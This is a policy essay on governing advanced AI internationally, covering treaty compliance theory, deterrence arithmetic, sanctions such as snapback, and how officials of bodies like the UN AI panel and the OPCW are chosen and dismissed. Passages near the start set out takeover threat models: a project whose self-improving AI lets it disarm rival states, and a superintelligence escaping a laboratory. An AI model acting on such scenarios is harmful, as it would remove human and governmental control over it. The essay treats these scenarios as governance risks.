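Supporters of national authority can accept these drawbacks if they think a central body might become uncontrollable. The IAEA depends on its members for money, staff and any force that backs its decisions. If it abused its position, they could stop paying or leave. An organisation that owned superintelligence might not need its members, because AI systems could replace its staff, earn its income and defend it against members that had left. A bad director-general, or one member that plotted successfully to take over the organisation, could then keep control permanently. A bad national government would still have to deal with other governments that it doesn't control.

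Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how an AGI project could become a de facto world government without anyone planning it. The project would have to decide whose instructions and values its AI should follow, and the obvious choice would be its own governing board. If the AI then improved itself very quickly, the project could gain a large enough lead to disarm other countries and stop them from building anything similar. Whether to hand power back would be the project's own choice. This scenario depends on rapid and lasting progress that doesn't need much help from outside the project. Forethought considers the scenario speculative but can't rule it out.

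Forethought argues that a multinational project would also be the hardest for outsiders to restrain. A government can watch a private company on its territory and take it over. Other countries can threaten a single government with war, or withhold the equipment it needs to make chips. But an alliance could have stronger armed forces, control the whole chip supply chain and face fewer rivals.

Among government projects, however, Forethought prefers one shared by several democracies to one run by a single country, because the others can resist if one of them turns authoritarian. It also thinks that a government would probably seize a private project that became very powerful, and would do so in a hurry.

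Those internal checks need to be strong. Forethought's own draft treaty lacks the founders' veto, so the partners of an authoritarian American government might have little recourse except their kill switches.

The objection also applies to a national project. An American project with superintelligence could dominate the world just as an international one could, and the United States has only about 4 percent of the world's people. Keeping authority national prevents such domination only if several countries stay roughly equal in AI, which would give them a strong reason to race.

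A ban differs because nobody, including governments, would own superintelligence. In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, MIRI replies that governments can already prohibit dangerous technologies, including chemical weapons, and that nuclear arms treaties didn't produce totalitarian states. Enforcement needn't intrude much on ordinary people as long as training requires many specialised chips and a lot of electricity.

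This reply is convincing for limits on chips and large training runs, but less so for MIRI's restrictions on research, which would require officials to monitor scientists. MIRI also accepts that in ten years people might be able to do serious AI development on a laptop if chips and algorithms keep improving. It wants governments to prevent that improvement, but if they started late or failed, they would have to monitor far more people to enforce the same ban.

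### States that regulate badly or not at all

A country that relies on national law can influence foreign companies mainly by controlling access to its market, as the European Union does with its AI Act. But a developer can train a model without selling it in Europe, and a dangerous model may do harm before it is on sale anywhere.

Export controls are another option, and they might allow the United States to regulate itself before China agrees to do the same. Suppose American developers are twelve months ahead and must wait 90 days before using each new model, and each wait shortens their lead by its full length. Four waits would use up nearly all of the lead. The United States would then have to drop the rule, fall behind or persuade China to adopt it. With a 14-day wait, it could go through about 26 generations of models before facing that choice, but would gain very little time for safety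 work on each. Controls on chips could extend the lead, though they might also make China less willing to cooperate.

The United States is the hardest case because it hosts most of the leading developers. If Congress fails to pass a law, states such as California can still regulate companies within their borders. Foreign governments can test models that American companies release, but they can't enter an American data centre or order a training run to stop.

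For ordinary harms, a foreign government might accept this and concentrate on protecting its own citizens. But it couldn't protect them from a superintelligence that escaped from an American laboratory, so it would have to hope that Washington tightened its rules in time, or return to negotiating some kind of common control.

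## Can an international body make states comply?

A government gains little by resuming negotiations on common control over AI if the United States or China signs the treaty and then ignores it. Scholars have argued since the early 1990s about why states keep their promises. Some think that most breaches are unintentional and that a good secretariat can help to fix them. Others think that states break promises that are hard to keep unless they are punished for doing so.

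### Management or enforcement

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) makes the case for management, on the grounds that states seldom break treaties on purpose. It attributes most breaches to unclear wording, governments that lack the staff or money to do what they promised, and economies that take longer to change than a treaty allows.

Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half the members had fully reported how much of the chemicals they used. Most of the others were developing countries that didn't know how to collect the figures. Threats would have achieved little, so the treaty's members offered technical help and money instead.

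Chayes and Chayes don't expect states to comply perfectly with treaties. They compare treaties to speed limits on American highways, where many drivers go ten miles an hour over the limit and the police tolerate it because the roads still work. Chayes and Chayes also admit that nobody can prove that states generally keep their treaties. They assume that states do, because governments sign only treaties that suit them and officials follow rules by habit.

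In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom reply that a good record of compliance may show only that states choose easy treaties. They judge a treaty by its depth, which they define as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979 had little depth, since it let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent.

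As treaties get deeper, Downs and colleagues expect penalties to get heavier, and trade law fits this. Under the postwar trade agreement a country could veto a ruling against itself, and members authorised retaliation only once. When they agreed to much deeper cuts in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization (WTO), which authorises retaliation unless every member objects. (The United States has since blocked its appeals court.)

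Some evidence suggests that states can cooperate deeply without enforcement. The deep nuclear cuts at the end of the Cold War had no penalties attached. Downs and colleagues attribute the cuts to the political collapse of the Soviet bloc, which is plausible but also convenient for their theory. They concede that new ideas, technologies and prices have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement have combined.

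Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 a treaty limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone could check, and ships discharged several times the legal amount. In 1978 governments began to require separate ballast tanks instead, and almost every owner complied. Port inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, and a port could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. The new rule was easier to manage and carried a much more effective penalty.

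An agreement to report AI incidents would be shallow, so help and clear wording might be enough to get states to comply. A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would be very deep, because American and Chinese companies already train models with far more compute than that. The ban would be shallow only for leaders who thought racing was suicidal and wanted to stop anyway.

### How long a punishment must last

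The two-state game shows why deeper agreements need more punishment. Suppose the two states play it every year, and each stops cooperating for good if the other cheats. The condition for compliance uses four symbols:

- *R* is what a state gets in a year when both hold back (3 in the table).
- *T* is what it gets in a year when it races and the other holds back (4).
- *P* is what it gets in a year when both race (1).
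- *δ* is the weight it gives to next year compared with this year, between 0 and 1.

A state that always complies gets *R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R* / (1 − *δ*). A state that cheats gets *T* once and *P* in every later year, or *T* + *δP* / (1 − *δ*). Complying is at least as good if:

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

With the numbers in the table this is one third, the figure given earlier. If the punishment lasts only *n* years, the condition becomes:

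*T* − *R* ≤ (*R* − *P*) × (*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*ⁿ)

The left side is the gain from cheating, and the right side is the loss from the punishment that follows. At a *δ* of 0.95, one year of punishment is enough when *T* is 4. If a year's head start in AI raised *T* to 20, the punishment would have to last twelve years. If *T* were above 41, even endless punishment would not deter cheating.

Downs and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs only two periods of punishment to hold, but no punishment can sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent. They add that the violator must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained from the violation, whether or not that loss matches the harm it did to others.

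Twelve years of racing would also punish the state that had kept its word, since it too would get 1 a year instead of 3. That state would have a strong reason to forgive the cheat early, so the threat of punishment would do little to deter a state that expected this.

### When members hesitate to punish

A simple test takes this hesitation into account. A penalty deters a breach, on average, if:

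*p* × *q* × *F* > *G*

As before, *p* is the chance of detection and *F* is the violator's loss from the penalty. The new terms are *q*, the chance that members impose the penalty once they know of the breach, and *G*, the violator's gain. In the first version of this test, *p* × *F* > 1, members always imposed the penalty and the gain was 1.

| | *p* | *q* | *F* | *p* × *q* × *F* | Deters a gain of 1? |
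|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent inspectors, hesitant members | 95% | 10% | 8 | 0.76 | No |
| Perfect inspectors, hesitant members | 100% | 10% | 8 | 0.80 | No |
| Double the penalty, members hesitate more | 95% | 4% | 16 | 0.61 | No |
| Mediocre inspectors, willing members | 50% | 50% | 8 | 2.00 | Yes |

Better inspectors hardly help if member states won't act on their findings. Heavier penalties can backfire, because sanctions usually also hurt the states that impose them, and a government reluctant to enter a small trade war will be more reluctant to enter a large one. A government may also hold back because it needs the violator's help with something else.

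Five powers signed a naval treaty in Washington in 1922. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was nonetheless 20 percent larger than Japan had announced, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the treaty's limit. According to a historian whom Downs and colleagues cite, the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding properly to those it knew about.

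The value of *p* would depend on what an AI treaty limited. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but no test can prove that an AI model lacks a dangerous ability. Inspectors could therefore enforce a limit on chips more reliably than a limit on what models can do.

### A breach that nobody can reverse

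Both conditions assume that members can still punish a state after it has cheated. Suppose instead that a cheating state has a chance *s* of winning a permanent lead before anyone responds. If it succeeds, it gets 4 every year from then on. If it fails, both states race and get 1. The state does better by complying only if:

*δ* × (1 − *s*) ≥ 1/3

At a *δ* of 0.95, deterrence fails when the chance of a permanent lead is above about 65 percent. If the lead were worth 10 a year instead of 4, deterrence would fail above about 22 percent. Heavier penalties for failed attempts would raise these limits, but they wouldn't deter a government that was confident of winning, since the winner could refuse to accept them. Penalties also wouldn't deter a government that builds something it can't control because it doesn't believe the warnings.

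An AI body would have to stop the most dangerous breaches before they succeeded. Chayes and Chayes recount that American officials in the late 1970s set a similar standard for arms control, asking whether they could identify a significant evasion in time to respond effectively. With missiles, they usually had years. A large cluster could finish an illegal training run in hours or days, but a company needs months or years to build the data centre and collect the chips. Inspectors would therefore have much more time to respond if they monitored construction and chip deliveries instead of waiting for the training to start.

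MIRI's draft agreement lets members go as far as sabotage and bombing because these are meant to stop an AI project, not just to penalise it.

### What 224 studies found

A 2022 statistical synthesis led by Steven Hoffman of York University in Canada tested whether treaties achieve their goals. His team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects quantitatively, as he describes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*.

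The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and pollution. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and then looked for features that went with better results. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average.

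In those five fields, treaties did better if they had an enforcement mechanism, meaning that a court, committee or other legal authority could impose a specific consequence, such as a fine or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This supports Downs and colleagues, and suggests that an AI body that only collected reports might have little effect.

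Trade treaties worked with or without a formal enforcement mechanism, perhaps because members can punish each other anyway. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that trade rules rest on an exchange of concessions, so a country that breaks them can lose what it got in return. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange, and a government gains nothing by mistreating its own citizens in response to another country's violations. A limit on AI training is closer to trade, because each state benefits from the other's restraint and can end its own if the other breaks the limit.

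Two other findings support the management school. Smaller negotiating forums were associated with larger effects, and studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Negotiations and public promises may therefore change behaviour more than legal obligations do.

The synthesis is weaker evidence than its headline result suggests. The world has more than 250,000 treaties, and the synthesis covers only the 53 that researchers had studied quantitatively. A Z-statistic also depends on the size of a study, so a large study of a tiny effect can produce a higher Z-statistic than a small study of a big one. The selection problem applies to penalties too. If states accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to keep, penalties will look more effective than they are.

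The team included only treaties among three or more countries, which is the most serious gap for AI. It leaves out the arms agreements the United States made with the Soviet Union and later Russia, the closest precedents for a deal between the United States and China.

### Iran and North Korea at the Security Council

Iran's case shows how much the result of a Security Council referral depends on politics. When the IAEA's Board reported Iran in 2006, Russia and China let the Council order Iran to stop some of its nuclear work and then impose several rounds of sanctions.

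The Board found Iran in breach again on 12 June 2025, because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Iran stopped cooperating with inspectors and has kept them out of the bombed sites since. The Board demanded access in June 2026 but did not yet refer the case to the Council, according to the Associated Press's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026).

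The IAEA Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September, fifteen months after the original finding. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to the Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Russia and China voted against, and because either could veto action by the Council, Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers such action unlikely. The IAEA's powers had not changed since 2006, but *q* had fallen close to zero.

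Bombing Iran may have set its nuclear programme back, but it also made detection harder. Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The Agency does not know how much of it survived. Iran has offered to let inspectors back only as part of a wider diplomatic deal, and in November its ambassador still blamed the attackers for the disruption, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by Iranian state media.

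Chayes and Chayes counted North Korea as a success for outside pressure because it had accepted inspections in 1992. In March 1993, around the time their article appeared, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board reported it to the Security Council, which asked it to reconsider but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal, then left in 2003 under a clause that requires only three months' notice. The Council imposed broad sanctions in 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear bomb. By then sanctions could make the weapons more expensive but couldn't eliminate them.

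American pressure worked better on South Korea and Taiwan, which gave up plans for plants to extract plutonium in the 1970s. Both depended on the United States for their defence, and neither had a bomb.

### Snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a penalty that no veto could block. The Security Council suspended its sanctions but agreed in Resolution 2231 that they could "snap back" as follows:

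1. Any state in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments.
2. This started a 30-day clock.
3. Within that time the Council could vote to keep the sanctions lifted.
4. If it passed no such resolution, the old sanctions returned automatically.

Russia could veto new UN sanctions on Iran, but its veto could not stop the old ones from returning, because they would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered this process on 28 August 2025. In September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four of fifteen votes, and they returned at the end of the month.

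Russia and China have refused to accept this, and they have obstructed what came next. Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, reports that in August the Council still hadn't agreed who would lead its committees for the year. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension for the experts who monitored the sanctions, even though eleven members supported it. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* quotes the Russian delegation's argument that Resolution 2231 had expired in October 2025. (Russia had ended the UN's panel on North Korea with a veto in 2024.)

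The sanctions returned by default, but monitoring them required a new vote, which could be vetoed. An AI treaty that copied this snapback mechanism would also have to renew the inspectors' mandate and budget by default. It would need a waiting period much shorter than 30 days, since an illegal training run could finish long before that.

Snapback also worked only against Iran. When the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, Iran had no way to impose a comparable penalty. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year.

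### Why Montreal held and Canada left Kyoto

The Montreal Protocol punishes states that stay outside it. Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with non-members, and they also restricted trade in products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Customs officers apply these rules without waiting for a council to vote, so *q* is high. Poorer members also get money to help them comply. Every UN member has joined.

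Downs and colleagues think this success says little about deep cooperation. They cite economists who found that the treaty mostly recorded cuts that countries were willing to make anyway, and most of the early cuts came before ratification. If they are right, the trade rules did more to stop production from moving to non-members than to force the main producers to make cuts. Rules that prevent such moves would still be useful for AI, since developers could also move to non-members.

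The penalty in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, was weaker than it looked. A country that missed its target for 2008 to 2012 had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 percent, and couldn't sell emission permits in the meantime. But governments had not yet agreed on targets for the next period, and any country could leave on a year's notice.

Canada had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but they were well above that level. In December 2011 it announced that it would leave the protocol, and its withdrawal took effect a year later. Its government said that staying would have meant spending about C$14 billion on permits. Canada drew some criticism for leaving.

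The deterrence test uses the smaller of two penalties, the one for staying in breach and the one for leaving, because a violator can choose between them. The Kyoto Protocol's penalty for leaving was close to zero, so its penalty for breach hardly mattered. A country that left the Montreal Protocol would face its trade restrictions on non-members. An AI treaty could similarly restrict trade in advanced chips with any state outside it, including one that had left.

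### What could work against the United States or China

Most of these mechanisms work far better against weak states than against the two that matter most for AI.

| Mechanism | Against weaker states | Against the United States or China |
|---|---|---|
| Technical help and clearer rules | Good for honest failures | Good for honest failures, useless against a deliberate race |
| Security Council penalties | Possible if no permanent member objects | Either can veto them |
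| Snapback | Strong if the state has benefits to lose | Only if it agreed to the rule beforehand and needs the benefits |
| Trade restrictions | Strong | Moderate, and only if major suppliers take part |
| Retaliation by the other superpower | Rarely relevant | The most credible threat, but slow |
| Military attack | Possible, at high cost | Risks nuclear war |

The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk is probably the best example of a superpower reversing a deliberate breach of a treaty. A 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. The Soviet Union built this one in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The United States stayed in the treaty but linked the dispute to progress on further arms agreements, which the Soviet government wanted. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to remove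 the radar. But American satellites had spotted it six years earlier, and it had given the Soviet Union no decisive advantage in the meantime.

Trade pressure has occasionally made the United States comply too. In 2003 the WTO ruled against American tariffs on steel, and the European Union prepared to tax about $2.2 billion of American goods in return. President George W. Bush withdrew the tariffs within weeks. But steel tariffs mattered far less to the US government than a lead in AI does now.

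China has given way when it had little to lose by correcting a breach. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned ozone-destroying chemical, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Chayes and Chayes would see this as a management problem, since private factories had broken the rule and Beijing had little reason to protect them. The case suggests that China might act against a rogue AI company, but it is much weaker evidence of what China would do about a military laboratory.

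Restricting chip supplies is the strongest economic threat against either the United States or China, but it may be hard to carry out. Taiwan relies on American weapons and would be very reluctant to stop supplying the United States with chips. China is already under American export controls, so it would lose less from a new restriction than a country with full access would. It would have more to lose if a treaty first gave it better chips, with deliveries to stop if it broke the terms. The snapback of sanctions on Iran worked the same way, by threatening to withdraw relief that Iran had already received.

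China can hurt the United States in return. It restricted exports of rare-earth minerals during the 2025 tariff dispute, and the United States lowered some tariffs in the truce that followed. Each country can therefore punish the other without a vote in any council. An international body could make these threats more useful by quickly establishing what happened and having both countries agree beforehand which restrictions would follow which breach. That should raise *q*, because carrying out an agreed response would be less likely to set off a wider trade war.

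Members could also penalise companies. A port can detain a tanker even if it comes from a country as powerful as the United States. Similarly, a treaty could require Dutch engineers to stop servicing the machines of any factory that supplied an undeclared data centre, or require foreign customers to stop doing business with the data centre's owner. This could deter a company that was cheating on its own initiative. It would do much less if the American or Chinese government was running the project, covered the company's losses and already had the chips it needed.

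## Who should choose and dismiss the people in charge?

An official has to report a violation before a port can detain a ship or a supplier can cut off a data centre. Whether the official does so depends partly on who appointed them and who can dismiss them. An inspector who owes the job to the Chinese government has a reason to go easy on a Chinese laboratory. If the US government can dismiss the director-general, that official has a similar reason to go easy on an American laboratory.

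### Seven ways to fill a post

| Method | What it selects for | Who can capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Election by all members | Wide popularity, especially among small states | Regional blocs, and rich states that trade favours for votes |
| Appointment by a council | Acceptability to the council's strongest members | Any state or group that can block a candidate |
| Nomination by a secretary-general | Whatever the secretary-general values | The secretary-general, and governments whose support they need |
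| Competitive examination | Knowledge that a test can measure | Whoever writes or leaks the test |
| Secondment (governments lend their own staff) | Experience, and loyalty to the employer at home | The lending government |
| Regional quotas | A spread of nationalities | Regional groups that put forward one candidate per seat |
| Lottery | Nothing beyond the conditions for entry | Whoever decides who may enter |

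Most organisations mix these methods. In an election by all members, Tuvalu's vote counts as much as India's and is much easier to win, which is why many organisations have a council pick the candidate before the members vote. The UN recruits some junior staff by examination, but no examination can test whether a director-general will resist pressure from a superpower.

The founders of an AI body would have reason to borrow staff from national AI institutes, which already employ the hundreds of experts they would need quickly. But seconded inspectors expect to go home, where their government will decide on their next promotion. In 1985 a US Senate committee claimed that about a quarter of the Soviet citizens in the UN secretariat were intelligence officers, and that the rest also answered to Soviet diplomats. The claim came from a rival government, but it was easy to believe because the Soviet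 Union lent its staff to the UN for short periods.

A lottery works better for choosing a group than for filling a single post. Suppose that 4 of 40 qualified candidates are secretly working for a government. A director-general drawn by lot has a 10 percent chance of being one of them. If the organisers draw a panel of five, the chance that a majority are compromised is about 0.4 percent. A lottery also means that there is no selector to lobby beforehand or repay afterwards, although governments would then try to get more of their own people into the pool.

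### Merit and nationality at the UN

Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids the secretary-general and the staff to seek or take instructions from any government, and requires governments not to try to influence them. Article 101 makes efficiency, competence and integrity the most important criteria for hiring, and asks for "due regard" to recruiting from as many regions as possible. The chemical weapons treaty has a similar ban on instructions. Article III of both MIRI drafts, which sets up the staff, has no such ban, but one would be easy to add.

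In practice, nationality strongly affects who gets senior UN posts. The UN's yearbooks from 1947 to 2007 list the holders of about 80 of the most senior secretariat posts each year. Relative to population, Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland held the most posts. Sweden had about 0.1 percent of the world's people after 1950 but 4.3 percent of the posts. China averaged only 1 percent of the posts. Between 1965 and 2005, the share of the world's people living in Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand fell from 18 to 13 percent, while these regions' share of the posts rose from 41 to 45 percent.

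Merit explains some of this. Countries with more graduates and less corruption held more posts, although the link with corruption disappeared after allowing for wealth, diplomacy and other factors. The most consistent predictor was the size of a country's diplomatic network. A country whose share of the world's embassies grew by one percentage point tended to gain 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points in its share of senior posts. This suggests that lobbying helps countries win posts. But the figures describe countries, so they can't show whether a particular appointee was better than the candidates who were turned down.

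Officials who get the top job may help their compatriots. Across 25 UN agencies between 1996 and 2022, a country's share of the staff rose significantly when one of its nationals was in charge. Between 1950 and 2022, powerful states with populist governments were more likely than other powerful states to put forward under-qualified candidates.

The General Assembly has tried to stop countries from treating senior posts as their own. Its general rule is that no one should succeed a compatriot in a senior post, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments*. Yet Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024) finds that France has long held the peacekeeping department, the United States political affairs, Russia counter-terrorism and Britain humanitarian affairs. All four are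 permanent members of the Security Council, and a secretary-general needs the support of each to win a second term.

An AI body could easily end up letting particular countries keep particular posts too. Scher and colleagues list seven technical divisions, including one for tracking chips and one for controlling research, but Article III of their draft has no rule for choosing the division heads. If China always ran research controls, its nominee would have a lot of influence over which techniques the rest of the world could use.

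### How the UN chose its AI panel

The UN's scientific panel on AI is the best recent example of choosing experts for an international AI body. Its rules are in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution from August 2025. The selection took about five months:

1. Guterres, the secretary-general, opened a call for candidates on 25 September 2025. United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* (2025) asked for outstanding expertise in AI or a related field, such as law or ethics, and offered no pay.
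2. Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their judgement. The UN barred its own employees.
3. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries had applied by 31 October, according to United Nations' *FAQ*.
4. Guterres chose 40 of them, about one in 65. He had to balance regions and sexes, give "due consideration" to governments' nominees, and take no more than two people of the same nationality or from the same employer.
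5. The General Assembly voted on his list as a whole in February 2026. It approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, for a three-year term.

The panel's 19 women and 21 men come from 37 countries. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* shows that only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. The panel elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, as its chairs. One chair had to come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

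Governments argued most about their own role. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted more say over nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The July 2025 draft of the UN General Assembly's resolution didn't mention governments' nominees and limited only the number of members from one employer. The final version mentioned the nominees and also limited the number of members of one nationality, which looks like a concession to the developing countries.

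Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion* warned that the nationality limit might exclude some of the world's best experts. The United States has far more leading AI researchers than Germany but is limited to the same number of seats. The limit is probably still worthwhile for a panel that writes reports, since governments are more likely to believe findings that their own nationals helped to write. It would be less suitable for a team that has to understand what an American data centre is doing.

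The United States and Paraguay voted against the list. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). American diplomats also complained that the selection lacked transparency, but US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, Inquirer reports. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian member, who it said helped manage a large state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 names at once, so Ukraine could not oppose him without opposing the other 39. Voting this way makes it harder for governments to block individual experts they dislike, but also harder to keep a bad choice off the panel.

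The rules on conflicts of interest depend mainly on disclosure. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the panel's first report included no declarations of its members' interests. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The UN's climate panel keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them.

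A stricter rule would exclude industry altogether. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended experts with no direct ties to companies or governments. The European Union's scientific panel on AI has a less strict rule, which requires members to stay independent of every AI provider throughout their term (European Commission, 2025). The EU panel must also include at least one member from each of 30 countries if suitable candidates apply, so nationality could decide half of the 60 places advertised in the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*. Both rules reduce the number of eligible candidates who have recently worked on the most advanced models.

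All 40 terms on the UN panel end on 11 February 2029. If governments were quarrelling then, the panel could lose every member that day. Replacing a third of the members each year would avoid this and stop any one secretary-general from choosing the whole panel at once.

### The contest to lead the UN

UN Secretary-General António Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026 after ten years, and the UN has not yet chosen his successor. The Security Council recommends one candidate, who needs at least nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The General Assembly then appoints the new Secretary-General.

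The public part of the UN secretary-general's selection began on 21 April, when four candidates answered questions in live broadcasts (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026). There are now eight candidates. The Security Council tests their support in secret straw polls. Members mark each name "encourage" or "discourage", and the permanent members use red ballots. Candidates learn their results through the ambassadors of the countries that nominated them, according to People's Daily Online's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026).

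ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general as Dec. 31 deadline* (2026) gives the results of the tenth poll, on 30 November, for the four best-known candidates:

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Discouragements from permanent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
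| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan has more than enough votes but faces two possible vetoes, while Nusseibeh is one vote short and faces one possible veto. The system therefore favours candidates whom no great power opposes over those whom most members want. It can also fail to select anyone. The UN hasn't announced what will happen if the post is empty on 1 January, though some diplomats expect a senior official to act as caretaker.

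Governments have got around such a deadlock before. When the Soviet Union vetoed a second term for Trygve Lie in 1950, the General Assembly voted to keep him in office for three more years. The Soviet government then refused to deal with him, which made his job very hard.

The choice of the next UN secretary-general matters for AI because that person will take over the UN's AI programmes. If the rules stay the same, whoever holds the office in early 2029 will also draw up the list for the next scientific panel.

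### The removal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the 1993 treaty that bans such weapons. In May 1997 its members appointed José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, as its first director-general. In 2000, a year before his term was due to end, they renewed it by acclamation until May 2005.

On 28 February 2002, the American ambassador to the organisation asked Bustani to resign. The US government accused him of poor financial management, secrecy, negligence and destroying staff morale. Bustani has long maintained that the real reason was his effort to persuade Iraq to join the treaty, which would have sent his inspectors there while the US was preparing the case for war.

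Bustani refused to go, so the United States put a motion of no confidence to the executive council on 21 March. The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* records 17 votes in favour, 5 against and 18 abstentions. The motion needed the votes of two-thirds of the council's 41 members, so it fell 11 short.

The United States then asked for a special session of the conference of all members. On 22 April the conference dismissed Bustani with immediate effect, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions. Abstentions didn't count there, because the conference needed only two-thirds of the members present and voting.

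| | In favour | Against | Abstained | In favour, leaving out abstentions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council | 17 | 5 | 18 | 77% | Failed |
| Conference | 48 | 7 | 43 | 87% | Passed |

The council would also have passed the motion under the conference's rule. If the conference had required two-thirds of all members present, Bustani would have kept his job, since fewer than half voted to remove him. Many governments evidently didn't want to defend him or to condemn him, and he was dismissed because the conference's rule didn't count their abstentions.

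Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no authority, because a director-general wasn't an ordinary employee and the dismissal was a political decision. In July 2003 the judges rejected both arguments and ruled in his favour.

The judges called the reasons for the dismissal "extremely vague". They held that a fixed term protects the head of an organisation from political pressure, and would be worthless as protection if members could end it whenever they liked. In their view, members could dismiss a director-general for grave misconduct, but only after a hearing before an independent and impartial body, which Bustani had not been given.

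The tribunal awarded him his salary up to May 2005, less any severance pay, plus €50,000 for the injury and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million for the injury and planned to give it to the OPCW's work in developing countries. He didn't ask for his job back, and by then someone else had been doing it for about a year.

The ruling is unlikely to deter a powerful government. The OPCW had to pay the damages out of its members' contributions, so the United States paid only its share. In a similar case in 2026, the tribunal ordered the WTO to compensate two deputy directors-general whose contracts a new director-general had ended in 2021 (Kanth 2026, in *Trade*). Courts can make an unfair dismissal more expensive, but they usually act too late to keep an official in charge of an investigation.

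### How the WTO lost its appeals court

The United States disabled the WTO's appeals court, the Appellate Body, without dismissing anybody. The court had seven members, who served four-year terms that governments could renew once. Each appeal was heard by three members, chosen partly at random so that nobody could predict who would get a case.

Governments appointed members of the WTO's Appellate Body by consensus, so any government could block a candidate. In 2016 the Obama administration refused a second term to Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member, publicly citing rulings he had joined. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. It complained that the court was exceeding its powers, treating its earlier decisions as binding and missing its 90-day deadline. Other governments agreed with some of these complaints, but most still wanted to fill the seats.

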